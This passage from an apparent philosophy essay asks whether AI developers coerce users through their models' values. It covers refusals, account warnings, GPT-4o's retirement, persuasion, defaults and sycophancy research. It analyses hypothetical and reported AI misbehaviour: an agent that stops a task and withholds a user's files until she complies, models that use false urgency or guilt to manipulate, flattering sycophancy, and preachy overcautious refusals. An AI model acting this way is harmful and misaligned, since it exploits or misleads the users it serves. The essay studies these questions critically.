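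The same difference can arise between two identically worded refusals. An ordinary subscriber has no right to a private company's help in buying steak. But suppose a town distributes food vouchers through the same assistant, and the law entitles people to spend them on meat. If the assistant refuses to order a claimant's groceries unless she removes the steak, the town is threatening to withhold something it owes her. If she relies on the vouchers to eat, she has no reasonable choice but to give in, and the proposal meets both parts of Wertheimer's test.

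So whether a refusal is coercive depends on whether the user has a claim to the help the model refuses. The critic has to base that claim on something other than the refusal, such as a contract, a law or a duty that comes with running an essential service. It also has to be a right all things considered. In Garnett's example, an owner won't let someone into his walled garden unless she signs a contract. He restricts her freedom of movement, but he doesn't coerce her into signing, because she had no right to be in his garden. Likewise, a general freedom to buy food doesn't oblige every company to help with every purchase.

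According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought the right baseline depends on what is at issue. A customer who wants a refund can reasonably appeal to the advertisement, but a critic who accuses the developer of a serious wrong needs the moralized baseline, and therefore an argument about what users are owed.

Anderson's account doesn't rely on the baselines but leads to much the same conclusion about the steak. The developer controls its own software and has no power to stop the woman from walking to a shop. Machines that control where people go are more worrying on his account. Steingrüber and Baum mention a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed whatever its passenger wants, which limits her directly rather than by command. If the car also refused to let her out, its developer would be confining her, and we could call that coercion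 without a theory of proposals.

### Moral comment and tacit leanings

In the next case, the model does what the user asks but adds a moral comment. For example, it gives her a recipe for veal after a paragraph about the treatment of calves. The developer has proposed nothing. Even if having to scroll past the comment counts as a penalty, it is far too trivial to leave her without a reasonable choice. If she decides against veal, she may have changed her mind because of what she read.

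A critic could cite Mill's phrase "moral coercion of public opinion", but the same passage of *On Liberty* allows us to remonstrate with, reason with and entreat someone who is acting unwisely, provided that we don't compel or punish him. Mill feared public opinion because it could deprive people of their living, which he thought could be as bad as prison. A model's disapproval in a private conversation normally has no such effect. OpenAI's announcement treats "preachy" answers as a fault to fix, which seems about the right level of seriousness for most of them.

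The critic's strongest case would involve shame, as with the mirrored shopping carts Kiener describes. A model that remarked on a user's weight whenever she asked for a recipe might have a similar effect, especially if she couldn't turn the remarks off. On Frankfurt's account, she would be coerced only if she couldn't resist the desire to escape the shame, which will be rare. But if the developer designed the remarks to hurt enough to change what she eats, it would be imposing a penalty on her choices, and the remarks would be much closer to a threat than an ordinary comment is.

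A tacit leaning is even harder to fit into these theories, because the user may not know it exists. If a model's answers quietly favor shelter dogs over dogs from breeders, a user who hasn't noticed can't be giving in to a threat. So the better a developer hides a leaning, the less it resembles coercion on Nozick's account, even though hiding it may well make it more objectionable.

Garnett's wider concept of coercion supports the critic's case better. He thinks one person can subject another to her will by physically obstructing or compelling him, by arranging his options so that he has no eligible alternative, or by arranging his preferences so that he wants what she wants. The last includes manipulation and indoctrination. If a developer deliberately trained a model to make its users want shelter dogs, and it worked, this could count as coercion in Garnett's sense of something bad for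 the person who undergoes it. But Garnett reserves the word for cases where someone actively subjects another to her will, so a leaning that came from the pretraining text without anyone intending it would not qualify. Whether leanings change what users want is a separate, empirical question.

### A warning that the account will be closed

Suppose a developer writes to a user, "If you keep asking our model for ways into other people's computers, we will close your account." Unlike an ordinary refusal, this message can meet all six of Nozick's conditions. The developer wants to stop the requests, says what it will do if they continue, and has the means to do it. If the user believes the message and stops in order to keep her account, it has had its intended effect. The developer can't plausibly say it was only warning her of something that would happen anyway, since it adopted the policy to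 discourage such requests.

But Nozick's definition also requires the consequence to be worse than the normal course of events, and it isn't clear what is normal here. Most users keep their accounts, but those who repeatedly break the rules normally lose them, much as workers who shirk normally lose their jobs. If the baseline is what normally happens to repeat rule-breakers, the user who persists is no worse off than she should expect to be, and the developer is only restating its terms of service.

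On Wertheimer's account, whether a threat is coercive depends on the demand. The message about hacking resembles an employer's warning to staff to do their duties or be fired, because the user has no right to a service she uses to plan break-ins. If the developer instead threatened to close her account unless she deleted a hostile review, it would be using a power it legitimately has to enforce a demand unrelated to her use of the product. Theorists who count blackmail as coercion for this reason should count this threat too, if the prospect of losing her account left her no reasonable choice but to comply.

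Some people will find the demand about the review coercive even if the company is entitled to drop any customer it likes, and an example from Garnett supports them. A man tells the woman he is dating that he will leave her unless she cuts ties with her religious community. She has no right to have him stay, so a moralized account implies that he does not coerce her. Garnett thinks he does coerce her in the wider sense, because he uses her dependence on him to control a part of her life that is not his business. A developer could do the same to a user who had come to rely on its model.

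How much the user depends on the account also matters to philosophers who don't use baselines. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Joan McGregor's view that a stronger party can coerce a weaker one in a market if the weaker party has no other options and the stronger can influence whether she suffers a significant evil. Losing the account that holds a small firm's records might be a significant evil, but losing a chatbot used to plan dinners is not. Joel Feinberg, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, measures the pressure by how unwelcome the consequence is to the person who faces it. This makes it easier to show that an unusually attached user was coerced, but it has the odd result that anyone with a strong enough fear of something trivial can be coerced by it. Anderson would look at the developer's power instead. Closing an account does enforce a decision, but it normally limits only what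 people can do with the developer's own service, so it is more like the dry cleaner's refusal than a policeman's use of handcuffs.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The most thoroughly documented complaint about lost access concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users, who protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that it restored the model only for paying subscribers. Even subscribers didn't always get GPT-4o, since ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model regardless of the user's choice, as OpenAI confirmed that September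 (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026).

OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13. It said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and preferred its warmth. It said it was now retiring GPT-4o because newer models had improved in those respects, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. That percentage may understate demand, because it may include free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't say whether it had counted them, and even 0.1 per cent of a hundred million people is 100,000.

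OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business, enterprise and education customers could use the model in their own customised chatbots until April 3, and that programmers could still reach it through OpenAI's API, the interface for building software on its models. But the API was an imperfect substitute. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the most recent ChatGPT version from the API on February 17, leaving a version from November 2024 as the latest fixed one.

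Many users described all this as forced on them. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest and concluded that a "coercive deprivation of user choice" had turned private grievances into a campaign about rights. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6 per cent also contained demands about rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of posts with little or no such wording. Lai treats this as suggestive, since 31 posts are very few and the whole sample came from 381 accounts. Wu later studied 61,846 posts. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 29 per cent appealed to users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision, and 28 per cent said that nothing else was equivalent. Both studies show that some people felt coerced, but this doesn't establish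 that they were. Both also cover only people who used the campaign's hashtag, so they don't measure how many other users agreed.

In August 2025, OpenAI took GPT-4o away from users without setting a condition for keeping it, so it made no threat of the kind Nozick describes. The notice in January was unconditional too.

The partial restoration did contain a proposal, though. Someone who had used GPT-4o on a free account could now get it back only by paying for a subscription. If she refused, she was worse off than she had been in July, so by the last-version baseline OpenAI had threatened her. Frankfurt's merchant seems a much better comparison, because OpenAI had raised the price of something she could not have had without the company. On Frankfurt's account, the proposal would be a threat only if OpenAI had her in its power. Some users did describe a serious need for the model, including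 one who wrote that it had saved them from anxiety and depression. But charging a subscription for a chatbot is hardly an improper demand.

It is also unclear which version the last-version baseline should refer to. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. Users who had enjoyed the flattery were worse off than the week before, but it would be strange to conclude that OpenAI owed them the flattering version.

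Garnett's account is more favourable to the protesters. OpenAI wanted people to use its newer models and removed the old one, leaving ChatGPT users with only the newer ones. If someone had no reasonable alternative to ChatGPT, OpenAI had arranged her options so that she would do as it wished. This can't be true of everyone, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions of the model before it disappeared.

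The protesters' strongest complaint is probably about the lack of notice. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called losing it without warning "a huge blow". A company that encourages people to build their work around a product plausibly owes them time to adjust. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* shows that OpenAI can provide some, since those customers can switch on selected older models for a limited transition period. If OpenAI broke this obligation in August 2025, it treated its users unfairly, which would be wrong but would not be coercion.

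### An agent that stops halfway

An AI agent is a model that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Suppose a woman asks one to move her firm's files to a new storage service and delete the originals. Halfway through, the agent finds a document that seems to break one of its developer's rules and stops, leaving half the files in a workspace that only it can open. Or suppose she gives it $2,000 to book a trip, and it stops before buying the tickets.

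If the agent had refused at the start, she would still have had her files and her money. By stopping halfway, it leaves her worse off than if the product had never existed. She is also worse off than the advertisement promised, and worse off than she ought to be, since the files and the money are hers. Last month's version is the only baseline that might give a different answer, and only if that version regularly left people's property out of their reach.

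There is still no threat if the agent merely stops. It has caused damage, perhaps through the developer's carelessness, and she can demand compensation. But suppose it then tells her that it won't release the files until she promises not to publish a report that the developer's rules forbid it to help with. She now faces a demand backed by the threat of losing her own property. On Wertheimer's account, this is coercion if she needs the files badly enough to have no reasonable choice. Frankfurt's three conditions for having someone in one's power are also met, because she can't get the files from anyone else, losing them could ruin her firm, and the demand is improper.

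Anderson might hesitate to call this coercion, since the files may seem no different from the dry cleaner's laundry. But a person who can't access her money or records may be unable to pay her staff or defend herself in court, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that even economic deprivation may be one of the standard means of coercion. The more of someone's affairs an agent controls, the more its developer's power resembles the kind Anderson has in mind.

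The coercer may be harder to identify. Steingrüber and Baum point to whoever sets the model's values, which makes sense if the developer told the agent to hold property until users comply. But a developer that wrote only "stop if you see a violation" may never have imagined that the agent would make such a demand. Under most theories, a coercer must act intentionally, so this developer would be negligent but not coercive, at least until it learned what was happening and let it continue. Either way, a fairly simple remedy is for the developer to keep its rule and design the agent to hand everything back when it stops.

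### The reply that no model is free of values

Developers and their defenders reply to all these complaints by arguing that every model must have some values. No model can therefore depart from neutrality, they say, and no user can complain that she is worse off than she would be with a neutral one.

The first part of this is probably right. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that political neutrality is unattainable in both theory and practice, partly because declining to act can also favour a side. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) connects this to the political philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure and of aim from neutrality of effect, which would require an institution to have no influence on which views people come to hold. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible for a society's main institutions. It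 seems equally impossible for a model that answers questions from millions of people. A model that describes both sides of a dispute over abortion is still treating the dispute as having two sides and selecting which arguments to include.

Since a developer can't avoid giving a model some default values, critics can't reasonably object merely because it built values in. We also can't add a perfectly neutral model to the four baselines. But it doesn't follow that any particular value is unavoidable, and a developer can often turn a fixed rule into an adjustable default. OpenAI, for example, had already said it might loosen its fixed rule on erotica, and in January 2026 it was still working on a version of ChatGPT for adults.

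Neutrality can also be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz argued. Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it, including presenting a range of reasonable views, disclosing which way an answer leans, having many models with different outlooks in a society, and refusing. So a developer might make its model refuse to endorse a candidate in order to be more neutral, and a user might still experience this as the developer imposing its values.

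The reply also leaves out what can make a refusal coercive. The voucher claimant's complaint is that the town is withholding groceries she has a right to, so the town couldn't defend itself by saying that every assistant has to have some opinion about meat.

### Coercion as an argument for democratic alignment

If developers can't avoid choosing values, it matters who does the choosing. Steingrüber and Baum compare two answers. On what they call epistocratic approaches, moral philosophers or other experts decide how a model should behave. On democratic approaches, the people it affects decide. One argument for the democratic side is that experts would be coercing users by imposing values that the users don't share, whereas a fair vote would make the result legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument is more promising than one about authority, because models usually restrict people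 without claiming any right to command them. But for it to work, they say, four things have to be true:

1. It is possible to coerce people through a model's values.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it, and so prevent illegitimate coercion.
4. Approaches that rely on experts could not prevent it.

On the first condition, they accept for the sake of argument that coercion through a model is possible in principle, but say whether it happens depends on the circumstances. If the woman can easily buy her steak in person or through a different assistant, nobody has coerced her. They compare her to someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food, or whose bowling club requires trousers for men and skirts for women. That changes if the assistant becomes the standard way to shop, whether by law or in practice, so that she can't get meat without great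 difficulty. Their broad definition of coercion therefore gives a result close to Frankfurt's verdict on the man in seven-league boots, although it doesn't require a threat. A critic who accepts the narrower definitions will think they have described a loss of freedom that isn't coercion, though it may be just as serious.

The second condition relies on moral uncertainty. Reasonable people disagree about which values are correct, so a developer can't justify its rules by showing that they are the right ones. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that someone who is uncertain about ethics in general needs to explain why she is so sure that coercion is wrong. She might answer that we are more certain about some moral claims than others, which seems fair.

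A rule may also be justifiable without certainty. One way is to "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which means weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true, multiplying that weight by how good or bad the theory says an option is, and choosing the option with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is 70 per cent confident that helping someone buy meat is mildly good, worth 1 point, and 30 per cent confident that it is gravely wrong, worth −10. Helping scores 0.7 − 3, or −2.3. If refusing scores 0 on both theories, then by this method the developer should refuse, even though it thinks the purchase is probably fine. A user might therefore not feel that this justification had been addressed to her.

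A vote has its own problems, which bear on the third condition. Somebody must decide who can vote and how, and those decisions already rest on values, such as equality, that some of the people affected may reject. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply would agree on very little. If the agreed rules were not enough to govern a model, developers would have to add others, and users who rejected those would have the same complaint as before.

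The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet. If coercion requires that users have no real alternative, experts can prevent it by always keeping several models with different values available for each purpose. Nobody would then have to use a model whose values she rejects, even if she had no vote on any model's values. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopolies and models that all share the same values.

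## Influence that is not coercion: persuasion, defaults and manipulation

In most conversations, a model answers rather than refuses, and its values affect which considerations it brings up, in what order and how warmly. Defenders of the developers say this is nothing worse than influence, because users can disagree with an answer, ask for the opposite case or close the window, and nobody has threatened them.

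A model's default values do not involve a threat to its users. But a doctor who explains the risks of smoking to a patient and a con man who talks him out of his savings both influence him without threats, and we judge them very differently. The absence of a threat is reassuring only if the model's influence is more like the doctor's.

### Reasons, arrangements, tricks and threats

Suppose a developer wants more people to adopt dogs from shelters, and a woman asks the developer's AI assistant to help her find a puppy. The assistant could tell her that the local shelters are full and that adopting costs less than buying. This is rational persuasion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines as influence that is open about its goals and offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It works only if the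 argument holds up when the other person examines it.

The assistant could instead list the shelters first and the breeders underneath, where the woman can find them by scrolling down. This is a nudge, a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose while leaving every option open and easy to take.

Or it could tell her, falsely, that one particular dog will be put down tonight. This is manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues define as deliberately getting round or weakening someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. False urgency is one of the eight manipulative techniques they look for, which also include appeals to guilt and fear, and false promises.

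Finally, suppose the woman had given the assistant money to buy a dog, and it refused to return the money until she agreed to adopt. That would be coercion, because the assistant would be using a threat to take away her acceptable options. If it only declined to search for breeders, she would have one option fewer, but the assistant would not have coerced her.

We can therefore classify an influence by asking whether it gives reasons, arranges options, bypasses judgement or removes acceptable options. A robber also gives his victim a reason to hand over her wallet, but he creates that reason by pointing a gun at her, whereas an assistant that mentions the full shelters is reporting a fact that would be true anyway. A lie looks like a reason to the person who believes it, so the woman using the assistant can't always apply the test herself. She may need to know whether the dog is really in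 danger, or what the developer trained the assistant to do.

### Defaults and why people keep them

People tend to keep whatever option applies if they do nothing, even when changing it would take only a minute. This default effect has several likely causes. Changing a setting takes effort, and people first have to find out that it exists. They may also read a default as a recommendation from whoever chose it. Finally, they may see the default as something they already have and be reluctant to give it up because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than we value an equal gain.

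*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. This means roughly that if half of people would choose an option when they had to opt in, about three quarters would end up with it when they had to opt out. The effect varied considerably between studies, and in two of them the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

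Those studies concerned matters such as purchases and environmental choices, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many people keep a chatbot's default values. Effort may matter less for a chatbot, since a user can often change its approach by typing a sentence. It is also unclear what she would feel she was losing by doing so. Implied endorsement seems more important. Someone who asks about a wealth tax and gets a calm, balanced answer may assume an expert would answer the same way, and never think to ask for anything else.

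An adjustable default fits the definition of a nudge. OpenAI's default of presenting both sides of a political question predictably affects what people read, but anyone who wants the case for one side can ask for it. A fixed rule against helping with something doesn't fit the definition, because users can't change it by asking.

An adjustable default can stop being a nudge if a business has changed it and won't let the user change it back, because it is then effectively fixed for that user. Tacit leanings are harder to classify. A woman whose assistant has an unstated leaning towards animal shelters over breeders could easily ask about breeders, but if she hasn't noticed the leaning, she has no particular reason to ask and probably never will.

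### How far a user can move a model's values

A default is easy to change only if the model keeps to the change. Researchers have mostly tested this on single answers, but *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) followed conversations over ten turns. The researchers used three models that anyone can download, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and wrote ten scenarios in which two respectable values conflict. In five, self-direction conflicts with security, as when someone's personal autonomy clashes with social expectations. In the other five, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) conflicts with power (here, advancing one's own interests).

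Another model played the user and, in most conditions, pressed for one of the two values. In some conditions the researchers also steered the assistant towards the same value or the opposite one, either with written instructions or by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To measure the result, they trained a simple classifier to estimate from the activations how strongly the assistant represented each value. At every turn they subtracted one value's score from the other's, then averaged the differences over the conversation.

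Without pressure, all three models leaned towards self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. When only the simulated user pushed for a value, the models tended to shift towards it. A user who pushed for power could move the average past the midpoint, but one who pushed for security only weakened the lean towards self-direction.

The user did less well when the researchers steered the assistant toward the opposing value. The value the model initially favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 such cases, so the user tended to win when arguing for that value and lose when arguing against it.

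Some changes also wore off. In one set of conversations, the smaller Llama had drifted back to universalism by the seventh turn, even though the written instructions and the user both favoured power. Altering the activations had a more lasting effect, but in some directions it made the models repeat themselves.

No humans took part in the study, and real users may be more persuasive or less consistent than simulated ones. The classifier was only moderately accurate, and Liscio and colleagues did not check its classifications of these conversations against human judgement. The simulated user also argued for a value during the conversation rather than telling the model outright to take the other side. If commercial models behave similarly, a default could be less adjustable in practice than it is under the rulebook. A user who asked for a more cautious adviser might get one for only a few turns.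 She could ask again, so the harm would be small, but she might not notice that the model had reverted.

### What conversations do to people's values

The critic's claim that models steer their users also needs evidence about people. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current city. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each.

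Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and never to advocate a value or recommend what to do. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations.

The people who had talked to a model then gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with the readers, they moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, which is conventionally a small to medium effect. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, mostly by raising the importance they gave to achievement and power. How much participants liked or trusted a model didn't predict how far they moved.

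By the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, the difference had shrunk to almost nothing. The whole session typically took about half an hour, so the effect had faded within minutes. Participants rated their own success as more important, which lowered the relative position of everything else, but they didn't report caring much less about other people. We don't know whether the shift changed the substance of their advice, because Rahman and colleagues did not score which side the advice took. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading, which may account for part of the result.

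This influence is hard to classify. The models offered considerations, as a persuader would, but they weren't supposed to be arguing for anything, so participants had no argument to scrutinise. It also could have happened without anyone at the three companies intending it. The experiment suggests that an unstated leaning can shift people's priorities, at least briefly.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people spent five minutes with a chatbot told to shift their moral judgements. The shift remained two weeks later, whereas neutral chats had changed nothing.

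Akbulut and colleagues tested deliberate persuasion on a much larger scale, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Their nine experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements. About two thirds of the participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to win them over to one side. The researchers also instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques on half of these people and not to deceive the other half. The remaining third of the participants read cards that also favoured one side.

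On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did and made them more willing to take a step such as signing a petition. On investments, both versions made people more likely to stake part of what they believed was a real bonus on the strategy they had chosen. The results for health were weaker, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening the views people already held. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on almost every measure, so a finding about Americans may not hold elsewhere.

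This experiment shows what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade, and ordinary users don't normally talk to a model with hidden instructions. But one result is relevant to built-in values. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique, such as appealing to fear or guilt, in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to. It still did so in 8.8 per cent when it had a goal but was instructed not to deceive.

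### Models that agree with their users

Many models seem to agree with users or flatter them too much, a fault researchers call sycophancy. If developers were imposing their own values through their models, we would expect the models to disagree with users fairly often instead.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that, on average, the models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do 49 per cent more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. In a third set of examples, which included lying and forging a signature, the models endorsed the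 action 47 per cent of the time.

These figures concern people's actions, so they don't show that models also echo political or religious opinions. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and probably reflect American norms. But the results are evidence against the idea that a model presses one moral outlook on everyone, since a model that tells both sides of a quarrel they were right isn't promoting a particular view of how to behave in one. They also fit the earlier count by Huang and colleagues, in which Claude supported users' values about eight times as often as it resisted them.

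However, a readiness to agree is itself a built-in value, and it affects people. In three experiments with 2,405 American participants, Cheng and colleagues compared replies that took the participant's side with replies that didn't. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" than those given the other version, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. The differences were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict.

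Every participant got either flattering or critical replies, so we can't tell how much the flattering ones raised people's confidence and how much the critical ones lowered it. Cheng and colleagues also report, in their 2025 preprint of the same title, that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. This suggests that the model might influence a user by leaving out the person she hurt, without having to argue that she was right.

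Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more, thought they were better and were more willing to use the model again. Their preference makes it harder to say that the developer forced anything on them. It also gives developers a commercial reason not to correct the fault, even though a user who wanted an honest opinion about a quarrel did not get one.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to imposition in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They studied "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user hands over moral judgements to the model, so that its values might replace her own. For example, she might regularly ask it whether she is a good person, or write that she trusts only its ethical guidance. A Claude model rated each conversation that passed an initial screening.

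Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The risk was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where personal values matter most. Sharma and colleagues found that about 8 per cent of these conversations carried at least a moderate risk that the user would form distorted beliefs, adopt values that weren't her own or act against her values. In some of them, Claude called people it had never dealt with "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship.

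The researchers found no conversation in which a user had clearly ended up making value judgements that weren't her own. They did find people who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it. They treat this as one sign of "actualised distortion of action", which appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations. But their method depended on the user returning to the conversation and revealing that something had gone wrong. Someone who has thoroughly absorbed another's values would have no reason to complain, so the method was least likely to detect this kind of harm. The data, the model that rated them and two of the four researchers all came from Anthropic.

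Sycophancy was again the most common cause of risk to users' beliefs about reality. Claude confirmed something the user already believed more often than it made something up. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest this may show a weakness in training models on people's immediate preferences, but they allow that some people may genuinely want to defer to an adviser.

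### Whether it helps to tell users

If a leaning is troubling mainly because users don't know about it, developers might deal with it by telling them. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 149 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote short pieces on subjects such as their favourite food or holiday while GPT-4o suggested ways to continue their sentences. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, which the researchers had made by giving GPT-4o questions from the World Values Survey.

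Across the three groups that saw a chart, the AI's share of the finished text was about 20 per cent lower than in the group that saw none. Only one of the three differed significantly from that group. Its participants saw the chart without first answering questions about their own values, and the AI's share of their text was 24 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for people who saw no chart. The researchers had expected comparing the AI's values with the participant's own to work best, but it didn't. They also appear to have treated each person's two essays as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

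The experiment suggests that reminding people that a model has values can make them write more of the text themselves. It doesn't show that disclosure protects anyone's values, because it measured how much of the AI's text people kept, and most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart.

Other forms of disclosure have had less effect. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. The stated source made no significant difference to how much sycophancy affected them. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people wrote with an assistant biased towards one side of a debate and later reported attitudes closer to that side. Most hadn't noticed any influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. Users can learn very little about which way an answer leans from a label reading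 "AI" or "may be biased". Telling them that a model tends to side with whoever is asking might be more useful, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Why a large effect does not amount to coercion

The evidence reasonably supports one part of the critic's second premise, that a model's values can steer people. But even strong steering isn't coercive without a threat. A doctor who persuades nine patients out of ten to take a drug by explaining what it does has far more influence than a robber who frightens one passerby in ten into giving up her wallet, but only the robber has coerced anyone. A small effect on each user might add up to a large one across a population, but without a threat that wouldn't be coercion either.

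The size of an effect doesn't show whether the influence was manipulative. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often under one set of instructions as under the other, yet the difference in how many people it won over wasn't significant. They also cite Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that models were persuasive mainly because their answers were full of facts. If those facts are accurate and relevant, a large effect may only show that people are responding to evidence as they should.

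A critic could answer that any form of influence would leave people no alternative if nobody could resist it. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, mentions the philosopher Luciano Floridi's worry about "hypersuasion", which would be both overpowering and cheap to produce. If it existed, the critic might find some support in Frankfurt's account, on which coercion works through desires a person can't resist. But none of these experiments found anything close to it. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had vanished by the next task, and many of the people Gemini tried to persuade didn't change their minds.

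But influence can be wrong without being coercive, even when it does no further harm. Klenk points out that someone may manipulate another person for that person's good, such as better health. Akbulut and colleagues similarly distinguish harm in the outcome from harm in the process. If the assistant invents a dying dog and the woman adopts a pet she loves, she may be glad of the outcome, but the developer that trained it to lie to her has still treated her badly. Sharma and colleagues give an example without any lie. While talking to a model, someone who knows that a forest matters to her comes under pressure she doesn't notice, and she ends up believing that economic needs should come first. She has every fact right and nobody has limited what she can do, but her new judgement isn't really hers.

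Manipulation may be easier for critics to prove than coercion, but they would have to prove something about the means of influence. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, manipulation is deliberate, so a leaning that nobody planned doesn't qualify. That defense weakens once a developer knows about the leaning. If a company reads that a ten-minute conversation with its model makes people put more weight on their own success, and decides to leave the model as it is, it can no longer say that the effect is an accident of training.

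## Leaving for a rival AI service

Defenders of the developers have a short answer to the charge of coercion, which is that nobody has to stay. A user who dislikes how ChatGPT handles a subject can open Claude, Gemini or Grok instead. Stated exactly, the reply is:

1. A developer coerces a user only if she has no reasonable alternative to accepting its values.
2. A user who can switch to a rival service has a reasonable alternative.
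3. So a developer does not coerce a user who can switch.

This argument denies the third premise of the charge, and it would succeed even if a critic showed that a refusal contains a threat. But not every theorist accepts step 1. Wertheimer builds it into his test, and Frankfurt comes close to it when he says that the man in seven-league boots isn't in the robber's power, but Nozick's conditions for coercion don't mention alternatives. If a developer threatens to close a woman's account unless she deletes a hostile review, and she deletes it even though a rival would serve her just as well, Nozick could still say that the developer coerced her.

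Step 2 is where the evidence matters, because the phrase "can switch" covers four separate conditions:

- There is a rival of similar quality.
- The switching cost is low. This is what the user loses in money, time, data or quality by leaving.
- The rival has different values on the matter she cares about.
- She knows that it does.

A single rival has to meet all four conditions. A user who disagrees with an assistant's default values isn't helped by a free and excellent rival that refuses the same request, or by one whose values she prefers but that can't do her work.

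### Similar quality and the cost of moving

People who choose their own AI service have many rivals to pick from, though many employees and pupils don't get to choose. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tested ten models it classes as frontier models, from four American and five Chinese developers. How close these models are in quality depends on what a person wants. Almost any of them could plan a week of dinners. But many of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o said that nothing else was equivalent. They wanted a particular manner, so a rival that scored better on mathematics tests did not meet their need.

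Market shares are a poor guide to whether people can leave. A service might have 80 per cent of all users because leaving is hard or because most people like it. For someone who objects to that service's values, a rival with 2 per cent of the market can be as good an alternative as one with 40 per cent, provided it is equally capable. The number of people who already use several assistants would be better evidence, because those people have already done most of the work of switching, but it would still show little about people who use only one.

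Switching usually costs little for an individual who pays by the month, but her history is harder to move. An assistant that she has used for two years may hold notes on her job, her children and how she likes her letters drafted. She can copy old conversations into a file and give it to a rival, but the rival may use them differently. To take invented numbers, if she has 30 saved instructions and needs ten minutes to test each on the new service, the move would take her five hours. At the same rate, a firm with 3,000 instructions would need 500 hours.

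Whether five hours makes the alternative unreasonable depends on what she is escaping, which seems consistent with Wertheimer's test. Five hours seems a reasonable amount of time to spend escaping a rule she finds seriously wrong. Few people would spend that long to avoid a paragraph about the treatment of calves, so a developer can keep minor irritations in place as long as they bother users less than moving would. That is a reason to complain about how hard it is to switch, but not about coercion.

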